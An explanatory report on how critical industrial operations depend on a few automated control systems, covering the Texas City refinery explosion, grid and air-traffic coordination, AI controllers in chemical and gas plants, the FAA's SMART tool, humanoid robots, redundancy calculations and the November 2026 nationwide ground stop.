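# Dependence on a few automated systems in critical industrial operations, and what happens when operators are removed or overloaded

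## How industrial operations are controlled, and what operators do

Power grids, refineries, water works, railways and air traffic all depend on automatic control. Instruments measure a physical quantity, and a computer compares the measurement with a target and adjusts a valve, switch or motor to reduce the difference. This cycle repeats every few milliseconds or every few minutes, depending on the process, and in normal operation no person decides the individual adjustments. The software or machine that makes them is called an automated controller. An operator is a person who watches and controls the process, usually from a control room, and makes the decisions that the automation was not designed to make.

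Most industrial control equipment follows fixed rules and fairly simple arithmetic. Some plants use machine learning for some tasks, but several of the most instructive accidents involved no AI. When automation stops, or keeps running but malfunctions, the damage depends on what fails together, what people can still do, and how much they can handle at once.

### One reading, followed through a plant

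In March 2005 a distillation column at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overflowed during a start-up, and the explosion that followed killed 15 people. The *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the CSB, the US board that investigates chemical accidents, describes the column's instruments one by one, which makes the column a useful example of industrial control without AI.

The 170-foot column split a hydrocarbon mixture into a light part, which left the top as vapour, and a heavy part, which collected as liquid at the bottom. Some of the heavy liquid went through a furnace and back into the column, and the rest went to storage. The liquid level at the bottom had to stay steady.

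A sensor called a level transmitter measured that height, but only between 4 and 9 feet from the bottom of the column. A reading of 0% meant 4 feet of liquid and 100% meant 9 feet (height in feet = 4 + 0.05 × reading). The transmitter could not measure liquid levels above 9 feet, although the column extended another 161 feet.

The reading went to a controller. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a controller as comparing the measurement with a set point (the target value) and computing a command for an actuator, the part that physically moves. At Texas City the actuator was a valve on the line to storage. In "automatic", the controller opened the valve further when the level rose, which let out more liquid and brought the level back down. This is closed-loop control, in which the system repeatedly measures and adjusts by itself. The operator could also take over and set the valve's opening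 by hand.

The same reading appeared on a display in front of the board operator, the person at the control-room console. Two high-level alarms backed up the display. One sounded when the transmitter read 72%, or 7.6 feet. The other took its signal from a hardwired switch at 7.9 feet rather than from the transmitter.

Besides alarms, many refineries and chemical plants have a safety instrumented system, which acts without an operator. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and when a measurement crosses a preset limit it "trips" the process, forcing it into a safe state in which it can be left without harm. On a distillation column, it might cut off the feed and the furnace fuel. The Texas City column had no such system for high liquid level. After its two alarms, the next layer of protection was three relief valves, which opened at 40 to 42 pounds per square inch and discharged to an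 old drum with an open vent stack.

Several layers are needed because each one can fail. By the rough figures of HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, a company may claim no better than one failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, for an ordinary control system. For an operator who must respond correctly to an alarm, HSE assumes one failure in 10, and at best one in 100 where the company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. At the typical rates, the controller on a given loop would fail and the operator would not correct it about once in 114 years. In a unit with a hundred such loops, this would happen nearly every year. Not every such failure is dangerous, but enough are to justify a trip system behind the operator.

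The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. At Texas City, one transmitter fed the controller, the display and the first alarm, so a fault in it could give all three a false reading. During the start-up, the reading drifted down while the column filled. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the transmitter read 78%, or 7.9 feet by the formula. The first alarm had sounded ten hours earlier, and the separate switch never set off its alarm. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several components that should back each other up. HSE therefore wants protective systems to be independent of the control system, and wants companies to account for anything the two still share, including power supplies, wiring routes and maintenance staff.

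### The layer above single plants

A refinery can control the level in a column independently, but a power station has less freedom because supply on a grid has to match demand at every moment. In the United States, organisations called balancing authorities keep the two equal, each within its own area. The Department of Energy's *How it Works* describes the job in two steps. The day before, staff forecast demand from the weather, past consumption and people's habits, and commit generating units to run in each hour. On the day, they dispatch those units by setting the output of each one, using the cheapest first as far as the transmission lines allow.

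Much of the correction on a power grid happens faster than dispatch. Grid frequency, 60 cycles per second in the United States, falls when generation is short and rises when there is too much. The *Reliability Primer* (2024) from FERC, the federal energy regulator, gives the example of a sudden loss of a large generator in Kentucky, which makes frequency dip from Miami to Toronto. The momentum of spinning turbines slows the fall, and governors, devices on the generators that sense shaft speed, add power within a fraction of a second, before any operator can act. Automatic generation control, run from a central location, then adjusts output across the area, so by the time operators respond, several machines have already changed the situation.

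Traffic flow management is the coordinating layer for aircraft. Air traffic controllers keep individual aircraft apart, while the FAA's Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, prevents too many from heading to the same place at once. The FAA's *Air Traffic Control System Command Center (ATCSCC)* lists tools including ground stops, ground delay programmes, reroutes and miles-in-trail, which is a required spacing between aircraft on the same path. The Command Center develops the national plan through conference calls with towers, regional centres and airlines. Aviation Week's *An Inside Look At The FAA Command Center* gives a schedule of eight calls a day.

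Fleet control does a similar job for vehicles. The closest example in NIST's guide is a rail control centre, where one system polls each section of the railway for the status of its trains, signals, traction power and ticket machines, and sends out the operators' commands. It can also stop a train automatically if the track ahead is flooded or occupied. A company with a fleet of trucks or driverless taxis needs something comparable. Software that monitors and controls widely scattered equipment is usually called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition); its counterpart within one site, such as a refinery, is a distributed control system.

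### Why coordination gathers in a few systems

Part of the reason is that separate local views do not give anyone a national view. According to the FAA's history, the new Command Center took over the functions of four separate offices in 1970, which had handled central flow control, airport reservations, contingencies and altitude reservations. "You have to have somebody who sees the big picture," its staff manager told The Points Guy. Control of the grid has also been partly centralized. Counts of balancing authorities vary: the Department of Energy gives more than 60 in the United States, FERC gives about 101, and a breakdown by EIA, the government's energy statistics office, totals 66. Above them, FERC counts only 16 reliability coordinators, which have a wide-area view and the authority to step in.

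Central control also lowers costs. Suppose two neighbouring areas each need 100 megawatts. One has a 150-megawatt plant that runs at $20 per megawatt-hour, and the other has a plant that runs at $60. If each area dispatches its own plant, they spend a total of $8,000 an hour. If the plants are dispatched together, and the line between the areas is strong enough, the cheaper plant runs at full capacity, the more expensive one supplies the remaining 50 megawatts, and the total falls to $6,000 an hour. The saving comes entirely from making the decision in one place, without building anything new.

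Remote control also saves on wages. A SCADA system lets an operator monitor or control an entire network from one room in near real time, so the company no longer needs a person at every pumping station. FERC describes electrical substations as typically unmanned.

According to the same document, losing a centralised facility does more harm than losing a scattered one. A component whose failure alone stops the whole operation is a single point of failure. Grid rules guard against physical single points of failure through the N-1 criterion, which requires that the system always be able to lose its most important generator or transmission facility without overloading the rest. Control rooms and their software need separate protection, so NIST's model SCADA layout includes a second control centre. Centralised control therefore need not create a single point of failure, but it does make the operation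 depend heavily on the backup. The Command Center's flow-management software is ageing, and the FAA's *Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS)* sets out its replacement over five years. According to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), one company, Air Space Intelligence, won the contract for what will be the centre's "new technological backbone".

### The operator's work, quiet and busy

During normal operation, the control loops keep the process steady and the operator mostly watches. Operators read trends, change set points when the product or demand changes, release equipment for maintenance, keep the log and brief the next shift. Conditions can change quickly even on an ordinary day. A chart reproduced by FERC shows that when solar output disappears at sunset in California, other sources must increase their output by roughly 13,000 megawatts in three hours, though forecasters know to expect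 this.

During start-up, vessels are cold or empty and flows have not settled, so operators do by hand, in sequence, much of what the controllers will do later. Instruments that suit steady running may be out of range, as the level instrument with a 5-foot span was at Texas City. Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, reviewed 15 years of its own data in 1996 and found that incidents were 10 times more likely during start-ups than in normal operation. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, puts the figure at five, and the CSB cites both. The two bodies may well have counted different things, but either figure is a good argument for having extra people in the control room during start-ups.

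When a pump appears to have stopped, the operator has to work out whether the pump or its instrument has failed, while keeping the rest of the plant running. After the grid loses a generator or a line, its operators must identify what could fail next and, within 30 minutes, return the system to a state where it could survive that failure too.

In an emergency, operators have to decide what to give up. The Department of Energy describes three alert levels for a power shortage. At the first, the balancing authority calls on all available supply, regardless of cost. At the second, it cuts off large industrial customers who have agreed to this by contract, and asks the public to use less. At the third, it orders utilities to disconnect customers, usually in rotation. Texas did this for three days in February 2021, after extreme cold had taken generators offline. AI had no part in that, or in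 the extreme case in air traffic, on 11 September 2001, when the Command Center sent out the order to ground all civilian aircraft over the United States.

Operators' workload can change sharply within minutes. The CSB's timeline of the Texas City start-up shows this, although it gives only the main events and so undercounts the work. It records three adjustments to the furnace between 9:55 a.m. and 12:40 p.m. The relief valves opened at 1:14 p.m. In the six minutes before the explosion, the crew cut back the furnace fuel, opened the level valve fully, started a pump and then shut the fuel off, while the board operator was still trying to work out why the pressure had jumped.

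This unevenness comes partly from the physics. Temperatures, levels, pressures and flows in a plant depend on each other, so one disturbance pushes many of them past their limits together, and each has its own alarm. An alarm flood occurs when alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. Automation adds to the unevenness because controllers handle the small disturbances, leaving operators with long quiet stretches and the occasional large upset. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that this arrangement erodes the skill operators need during an upset.

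### Who makes the move

An advisory system recommends an action, which a person must carry out or approve. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies, gives an example that uses AI. A predictive model analyses data from the plant's control system, detects early signs of equipment trouble and alerts operators that they may need to correct something, but it doesn't adjust the equipment if they ignore the alert.

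Automatic generation control is a closed loop that does not require AI. When grid frequency shifts, it changes the output of generators without a person approving each step.

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for automation, watches it and steps in when needed. For example, the operator in the rail control centre gives high-level commands, which the system carries out along the line. A board operator also works this way when setting a target level and leaving the automation to adjust the valve.

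These terms describe how equipment or software is being used, which can change in a second. The Texas City valve was part of a closed loop in automatic mode, but in manual mode an operator set its position. A forecasting model is advisory while its output only appears on a screen, and becomes part of a closed loop once someone connects that output to a set point, even though the model itself has not changed. What the software can move without an operator's approval matters more here than how sophisticated it is.

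### Safe states and fallbacks

A fallback is the way an operation continues, or stops safely, when its automation is unavailable. The difficulty of providing one depends mostly on whether the process can easily reach a safe state. A delivery vehicle usually can, by parking. For industrial plant, HSE distinguishes passive protective actions, such as isolating the plant or removing its power, from active ones, such as emergency cooling, which have to keep working. Active protection depends heavily on electricity and other supplies, which may have been lost to the same fault that stopped the plant.

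Operators cannot easily pause a power grid. If supply falls too far below demand, generators disconnect automatically to protect themselves, which deepens the shortage and can shut down the rest of the grid. Restarting after a complete blackout requires "black start" units, mostly hydroelectric and diesel, that can start without outside power, and operators who know how to rebuild the network from them. In air traffic control, a ground stop holds only aircraft that have not yet taken off, so the fallback must keep working until those already in the air have landed.

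## Where AI systems and humanoid robots now take part in control

One of the best-documented cases of AI running part of an industrial plant by itself involves a distillation column, as the Texas City example did. The column is at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, owned by the synthetic-rubber maker ENEOS Materials. Since 2022, software from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control equipment, has set two of the column's valves without an operator approving each change. Several other AI systems put into live use by late 2026 only provide forecasts or recommendations, and a person makes any change.

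### Closed-loop AI in chemical and gas plants

The Yokkaichi column separates butadiene, a raw material for rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated account that quotes the plant's staff, the column was hard to automate because the liquid level had to stay steady while the plant used as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. Changes in the weather kept disturbing this balance. ENEOS had tried ordinary control loops and advanced process control, which typically uses a mathematical model to coordinate several loops. Neither handled the two valves well enough, so operators set them by hand and often had to intervene.

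Yokogawa's software uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, has the results scored by a rule called the reward function, and gradually learns to choose the actions that score best. A reward function that counted only steam consumption, for example, could train a controller to save steam even when that made the product worse. In the announcement from Yokogawa (2023), Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, called the design of the reward function the key to the method.

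The program first trained on a simulated plant. It then served as an advisory system, proposing valve positions that operators typed into the control system. After that, the team connected it to the real valves for 35 days in January and February 2022. A revised version started in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown, and ENEOS formally adopted the software in March 2023.

The controller works only within 5% either side of a target level, and operators can stop it. During the 35-day run, several of them phoned a member of the plant's team to ask whether they should stop it, because the software was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Staff told Yokogawa that if anything went wrong, they could stop the AI and return to normal operation. For these two valves, normal operation had meant an operator adjusting them by hand, so the fallback works only as long as operators can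 still do that job. The plant also still needs its separate safety instrumentation, because a learned controller will respond to a false level reading just as an ordinary controller would.

Yokogawa claims that the software cut steam consumption by 40% compared with what the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level under manual control. The figure does not cover the whole site. The company reports no problems during nearly a year of operation, and a member of the plant's staff put the controller's reliability at 100%. This record is encouraging, but a year is less than 9,000 hours, which is far too short to show that the controller meets even HSE's benchmark for an ordinary control system of one failure in 100,000 hours.

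There is also some doubt about how well the controller copes with changes to the plant. The 2023 announcement claims that the same control model remained usable after engineers modified equipment during a shutdown, but the later account describes a new version starting after a shutdown. They may be referring to different shutdowns.

The oil company Aramco has a newer and larger installation at its Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News, 2025) describes several coordinated agents, which are programs that repeatedly choose actions toward a set goal. They use the same algorithm as at Yokkaichi and control the core of the acid gas removal unit, which strips hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas with a solvent called amine. Steam then drives the gases out of the amine so that the plant can reuse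 it.

At Fadhili, Yokogawa again began with a simulator and then extended the agents' control one section at a time. According to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant*, the agents work through the plant's existing control system, and its interlocks, which block or shut down unsafe operations, remain in place. The article reports preliminary savings of 10–15% in amine and steam and about 5% in electricity. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* describes the project as still under detailed evaluation. The agents are running in a working plant, but they have a shorter public record than those at Yokkaichi.

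Engineer Live also says the agents can adapt to situations outside their training. Yokogawa defines its AI more cautiously, as able to handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent". Neither gives figures for this ability, and a simulator can only test the disturbances that engineers thought to include.

Borouge, a petrochemical company in Abu Dhabi, has a more ambitious plan to have AI run a whole control room. WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) reports that Borouge and the American automation company Honeywell completed a proof of concept in live production at the Ruwais site. The results "indicate the potential" for efficiency gains of up to 20% and a 20% cut in downtime, which is weaker evidence than measured gains. Borouge planned to demonstrate the technology further and assess whether to extend it. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell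 introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reported a product launch in June 2026. Neither the trial nor the launch shows that AI routinely runs the control room.

### Plants where the operator still makes the change

Evonik Oxeno, part of the German chemical company Evonik, uses AI at its sites in Marl and Antwerp to recommend operating conditions. According to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*, conventional process simulations need a lot of computing, which makes them awkward to use while the plant is running. Evonik's engineers therefore ran more than a million simulations in advance and built models that combine AI with the known physics and chemistry. When the composition of the feedstock changes, the models suggest within seconds the conditions that should use the least energy and still meet the product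 specification. Operators review the suggestions before they adjust anything.

At one of the distillation processes, Evonik's researchers found that daily steam use was 6% lower on average after operators received a dashboard based on the models in late 2024. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, changes in feedstock or production could explain part of the difference. The evidence is still better than most plants offer because the researchers published their method. Evonik is also developing automatic transfer of the results to its control systems, which could allow the process to be adjusted without operator action.

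At TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, an AI system only gives warnings. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* describes a trial of the Honeywell system on the delayed coking unit, which heats the heaviest part of crude oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. The software analyses live data and forecasts trouble, and the console operator decides what to do. In preliminary results, it forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before an alarm. That could be very useful to a busy operator, but the results are hard to judge without knowing how many false warnings the software gave and how many events it missed. If TotalEnergies switched it off, operators would go back to relying on the unit's ordinary displays and alarms.

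In October 2026, Honeywell announced plans for an AI platform at the Dangote refinery in Nigeria, and Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced plans for AI agents that would monitor control systems and optimise energy use. Chemical Processing distinguishes these plans from Evonik's models, which are already working in production.

### SMART and the flow of air traffic

The FAA's new planning tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), began limited operations around Washington's three main airports on 21 September 2026. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by 10 November the FAA was extending it to all 22 regional centres that handle high-altitude traffic. Air Space Intelligence supplies SMART under the 12-year, $875 million contract that also covers the Command Center's new flow-management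 software.

SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. The FAA says its staff previously had to gather such information from many screens and spreadsheets. The software predicts where demand will exceed capacity and suggests different routes or departure times, mostly before the aircraft leave. Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, describes it as predictive machine learning rather than the generative AI behind chatbots. House Democrats worried in October that the tool might "hallucinate safety-critical information", but a predictive model is more likely to go wrong by misjudging something like how many aircraft an airport can accept during a storm, and such an error can look plausible.

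By the FAA's account, SMART is an advisory system with national reach. Its suggestions pass through several groups of people before they affect a flight. Specialists at a single site near Washington, which Davis says is staffed around the clock, analyse the output and forward recommendations to the Command Center. The Command Center sends them to individual air traffic facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. Air traffic controllers still keep the aircraft apart. The FAA said in a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports* that SMART cannot "take over control of an aircraft".

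Alaska Airlines has used AI software from the same supplier to help its dispatchers, who plan and follow flights. One of the airline's managers said it took a while to convince the dispatchers that the software was a decision-making aid and would not "run rogue" (OPB, *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, 2026). The FAA's task is much larger because its plans have to reconcile the schedules of competing airlines.

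The early benefits are small. The FAA says SMART helped reroute 180 flights in its first weeks, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That amounts to about 30 hours of flying time, and to three or four flights a day over the 50 days between the launch and the national expansion. The savings are also estimates, because they depend on how long each flight would have taken on its original route. At the launch, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised only gradual improvement, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, which adds that the tool is meant to reduce delays, not to improve safety.

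The dispute over SMART is mostly about how quickly the FAA introduced it. AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* describes a letter of 9 October in which House members asked for the safety evaluations, including how the tool would perform in severe weather or an equipment outage. They also asked about an initial 90-day evaluation. If the 90 days began with the launch, the FAA expanded the tool nationally 40 days before the evaluation was due to end. The FAA and the Department of Transportation say they tested the tool in phases and trained employees before expanding it. According to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), the controllers' union said it had not helped design, test or implement the tool, so it could not comment on the effect on its members' work.

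Switching off SMART, the FAA's planning software, should not by itself stop aircraft from flying. The agency's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes it as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems. The FAA also said SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system after the nationwide ground stop of 13 November, which it attributed to a telecommunications failure. However, AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that 24 House Democrats asked how operations would continue during a software outage and requested an answer by 30 November.

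The question is reasonable because the dependence may grow. SMART is an enhancement within the software that is due to become the Command Center's new core system. Current staff planned traffic without it until a few weeks ago, but the longer they use it, the more they and the airlines will build schedules around its forecasts.

### Power grids, batteries and mines

Much less is public about AI in grid control rooms. In *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), Robert Lee, chief executive of the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, writes that companies with industrial plant have for years used machine learning for modelling, weather forecasting and similar support, while people kept direct control of the critical decisions. Lee names no utility that has let AI switch lines or dispatch generators.

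A forecast can have a large effect on a grid even when people make every decision to start a generating unit. Suppose an AI model predicts an evening peak of 30,000 megawatts and staff commit enough units for 32,000. If demand reaches 33,000, the grid is 1,000 megawatts short. A poor forecast from a conventional model would do the same damage. In either case, the harm depends on how much reserve the grid has and whether operators notice the error in time to start more units.

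Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that fully automated AI suits jobs such as balancing loads within milliseconds, because people are too slow. They propose this use but do not report on a particular control room. Speed alone is a weak reason to use AI here, because governors already act before any operator can, and engineers can test the governors' fixed rules much more thoroughly than a learned model.

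Lee reports "serious conversations, and some early deployments" of AI agents that make operating decisions in battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. At a battery site, an agent might use electricity prices and the remaining charge to decide when to store power and when to sell it. Lee doesn't identify any sites or say what the agents are allowed to change or who can override them. His company sells products for monitoring industrial systems, so it has a commercial interest in the risk. His account is good reason to think that companies have started using these agents, but it doesn't show how many have. Some mines have used driverless haul trucks for years, but these are a different technology because they move ore without deciding how the mine should run.

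### Humanoid robots

A humanoid robot has roughly the shape of a person, usually with two arms and either legs or a wheeled base. Such robots appeal to industry because they might work in places built for people, with stairs, doors and hand-operated valves. Sharma and Pursiainen divide such a robot's work into moving around safely and handling objects. They point out that tasks trivial for a person, such as turning a valve or picking something up, remain a significant challenge for a machine.

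Companies have so far given humanoid robots modest jobs. In 2024 the logistics company GXO began using Digit, a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics, at a warehouse in Georgia, where it lifted plastic tubs from wheeled robots onto a conveyor. That year BMW also tested a humanoid made by Figure at its factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where it placed sheet-metal parts in a fixture. Both robots worked out their own movements, but each site's managers and software determined what needed moving.

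Robots in the energy industry mostly do inspection work. Sharma and Pursiainen describe drones and mobile robots that check transmission towers, pipelines and offshore wind farms, and crawling and underwater robots that spare people from entering dangerous places. Inspection robots at substations and nuclear sites have generally moved on wheels, tracks or four legs. A robot that photographs a transformer or measures radiation gives operators information but does not control the plant.

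No humanoid robot is publicly known to coordinate an industrial operation in any of these settings. There is little reason to build one for that purpose, since dispatching generators or routing aircraft requires data and a connection to the equipment, which software can have without a body. A robot at a control-room console would only add motors and cameras that could fail.

A site can nevertheless come to depend on humanoids through the software they share. Suppose a factory has 40 robots doing similar work. If a motor fails in one, the factory loses 2.5% of its robot capacity and can probably send another to cover. But all 40 may run the same AI model, and an update that makes it misjudge a certain container would affect every robot that handles that container. Shared navigation software creates a similar risk. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that a robot finds its position by matching what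 its sensors detect to landmarks on a map, and that a wrong match can make both the map and the robot's estimated position inaccurate. In a corridor of identical doors, every robot in the fleet could make the same mistake.

The robots may also take their assignments from one fleet-management system, the software that tracks them, hands out jobs and prevents collisions. Agility sells a cloud-based system for its Digit robots. If the fleet software fails, 40 working robots may stand idle because they aren't receiving jobs. A robot that gets stuck may need a remote employee to look through its cameras and guide it, as robotaxi staff do for stranded cars. One small team can look after a large fleet as long as few robots need help at once. The model, the fleet software and the remote team therefore matter more than the number of robots when a company assesses how much it depends on them.

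### The systems compared by authority

Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four ways to combine people with AI. A person may have no routine part in the decision, supervise it and be able to override it, have to approve each action, or set the goals and limits within which the AI works. They regard the difference between overriding and approving as the crucial one. Software that needs approval waits while the operator is busy elsewhere, but software that the operator can only override goes ahead unless someone notices in time.

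The table uses a simpler division. A system advises if a person has to carry out the change, and acts with approval if the software makes the change once a person has agreed. None of the plants or agencies described here clearly uses a system that acts with approval, perhaps because approving every small valve movement would take up most of the time the automation saves. Evonik's planned automatic transfer would belong in that group if an operator still has to confirm each result, and otherwise in the group that acts without approval. The table omits Borouge's control room and Lee's unnamed agents because too little is public about their limits.

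| Authority | System | What it may change | Who can reject or stop it | If it is switched off | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Honeywell assistant, Port Arthur refinery | Nothing; it warns of likely events | Console operator | Operators rely on ordinary displays and alarms | Pilot |
| Advises | Evonik's models, Marl and Antwerp | Nothing; it recommends operating conditions | Operators | Operators choose the conditions without it | In live use |
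| Advises | SMART, United States | Nothing directly; it suggests routes and departure times | FAA specialists and local facility managers | Staff plan with the existing traffic tools | In use, national expansion under way |
| Acts with approval | No clear case | – | – | – | Evonik is developing automatic transfer of results |
| Acts alone within limits | Yokogawa controller, Yokkaichi | Two valves, within 5% of a target level | Operators; separate safety instrumentation also protects the plant | Operators set the two valves by hand | Routine use |
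| Acts alone within limits | Yokogawa agents, Fadhili gas plant | Settings in the acid gas removal unit | Existing interlocks can still intervene | The existing control system remains in place | Commissioned; under evaluation in late 2025 |
| Acts alone within limits | Humanoid robots in factories and warehouses | Their own movements during an assigned task | Site staff | People or other machines must do the task | Trials and early commercial use; none known to coordinate an operation |

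## How one failure can stop a whole operation

A company usually installs a backup for any automated controller, data line or control centre it cannot operate without. The backup often protects less than the company expects, because a common-cause failure can disable both units. A simple probability calculation shows how much protection is lost, and the network failure that grounded flights across the United States on 13 November 2026 shows how this happens. Officials found no sign that AI was involved in that failure.

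### Components in series and in parallel

Components are in series when an operation needs all of them. A remote pump may need a level sensor, a data line, an automated controller, a power supply and a motor, and it stops if any one of them stops. The availability of a component is the share of time in which it works. If the components fail independently, the pump's availability is the product of theirs:

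A = A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ

Suppose each of the five parts is available 99.9% of the time, or out for just under 9 hours a year. The pump is then available 0.999⁵ of the time, or about 99.5%, and is out for about 44 hours a year. Every part is a single point of failure, so each additional part the pump depends on lowers its availability, even if that part is reliable.

Components are in parallel when any one of them is enough. The operation then stops only when all of them are out together, so here the unavailabilities multiply, where U = 1 − A:

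U = U₁ × U₂ × … × Uₙ

If two automated controllers fail independently and each is unavailable with probability 0.001, both are unavailable at once with probability 0.000001, or about 32 seconds a year. A single controller would be unavailable for almost nine hours a year.

Most real installations combine the two arrangements. The two automated controllers may both send their commands through one network switch, which is in series with the pair. If the switch is unavailable with probability 0.0001, the operation loses about 53 minutes a year to the switch alone, and adding controllers will not reduce that.

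### The beta-factor model

Even without an obvious shared part like the switch, two identical machines have a lot in common. They often sit in the same building, run the same program and receive the same update from the same technician. The beta-factor model allows for this with a single number. It assumes that a fraction β (the Greek letter beta) of each unit's failures comes from causes that hit all the units at once, and that the rest strike each unit separately. If one unit's unavailability is q, the unavailability of a pair is roughly:

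U ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The term βq covers failures of both systems from a common cause, and the squared term covers separate failures that happen to overlap. With q = 0.001 and β = 5%, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is only 0.0000009. Both systems are therefore down together for about 50 times as long as they would be if their failures were independent.

| Identical units | Unavailability if independent | Outage per year | Unavailability if β = 5% | Outage per year |
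|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 8.8 hours | 0.001 | 8.8 hours |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 32 seconds | 0.000051 | 27 minutes |
| 3 | 0.000000001 | 0.03 seconds | 0.000050 | 26 minutes |

A third unit saves only about 28 seconds of downtime a year, because it only makes it rarer for separate failures to overlap, and such overlaps were already negligible. Keeping two units and halving β, the share of failures that disable both at once, to 2.5% saves 13 minutes a year. A company with money for a third controller would usually do better to spend it on separating the two it has, with different cable routes and power supplies, and a rule that nobody works on both in the same week.

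The model is crude because it assumes that every common cause disables all the units, when some would disable only two out of three. It therefore slightly overstates the chance of losing all three. The larger difficulty is estimating β. Failures that disable a whole set are rare, so a company has few of its own to count, and engineers have to judge β partly from how similar the units are and how close together they stand.

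For some causes, β can also be effectively 100% even when the average is lower. A bug that stops a program on a certain input will stop every computer that runs the program and receives that input. This happened to the main and backup computers in the UK air traffic failure of August 2023, which did not involve AI. An outage at an AI provider would likewise affect every backup that relies on the same provider.

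### Backups that are already out of action

Having two lines protects an operation from a single failure only while both work. *US FAA says error messages in telecommunications circuit prompted shift to backup* (Shepardson, 2026) describes how the FAA lost a pair of lines to two separate faults in September 2026. On Sunday 20 September, error messages appeared on a circuit at an air traffic facility in Philadelphia, so L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, recommended moving to a backup fibre line while it looked for the fault. The next day, a contractor working for New Jersey Transit accidentally cut the backup. The FAA halted flights to New York, Philadelphia, Boston and Washington for hours, and airlines delayed or cancelled about 9,500 flights.

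Nothing in that account connects the error messages with the cut cable, and neither involved AI. The failure seems to have taken some bad luck, though much less than the formula for two parallel lines implies. Once L3Harris had moved the traffic, the operation depended on a single line for as long as the troubleshooting lasted. In the example above, an outage is 1,000 times as likely with one line as with two independent lines.

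A backup may also have failed earlier without anyone noticing. Dallas lost its primary and secondary data paths in September 2025 after damage to two fibre cables, and both of the city's main airports stopped flights for about five hours. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop at Dallas* reports that the FAA also blamed L3Harris for not making sure the redundant equipment worked. The FAA traced the failure to telecommunications lines, not AI.

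Frequent testing greatly shortens the time this kind of hidden failure goes unnoticed. Suppose a backup line breaks on average once in ten years, and only a test reveals the break. If staff test the line once a year, each break goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the line is dead about 5% of the time. Monthly tests reduce that to about 0.4%, which is still four times the unavailability assumed for each unit in the table.

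### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

The FAA's network carries radar data and radio calls between thousands of sites and air traffic controllers, including those at the 22 regional (en-route) centres. During 2026, L3Harris was replacing the network's old copper lines with fibre. In May, L3Harris (2026) claimed that monitoring and "multiple layers of redundancy" ensured that problems would be found and fixed before they affected operations.

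On 21 October an L3Harris technician tried to install a new device at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The device, from Hewlett Packard Enterprise's Juniper business, translates between older and newer parts of the network. The installation failed, and work stopped. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave this account to a House subcommittee on 1 December, and FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes it at length.

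The technician returned on Friday 13 November. He did not know that the primary fibre line he was connecting had a fault, which made the connection too unstable for the device to configure itself properly. Bedford testified that he "ultimately forced it through". This set off a cascade on a backup copper line, and large numbers of signalling messages spread from there across the network.

According to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, the network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The newer routers stayed up. *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation* (Burke, 2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told CNBC the connection attempts overwhelmed Cisco equipment dating from 2001.

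Radar and radio signals began to come and go at 17 of the 22 en-route centres. WPXI's *FAA leader to face Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide* reports that the trouble at times affected both the primary and backup lines. The flood could evidently reach both, which made it a common-cause failure. Intermittent signals are also harder to deal with than a complete loss. If one line fails completely, staff can switch to the other and stay there, but if both keep dropping out and returning, nobody knows which to trust.

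The FAA stopped departures nationwide at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, when about 3,500 aircraft were already in the air. Air traffic controllers and pilots used the radio frequencies and radar feeds that still worked to land those flights safely, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Critical military, law enforcement and emergency flights continued.

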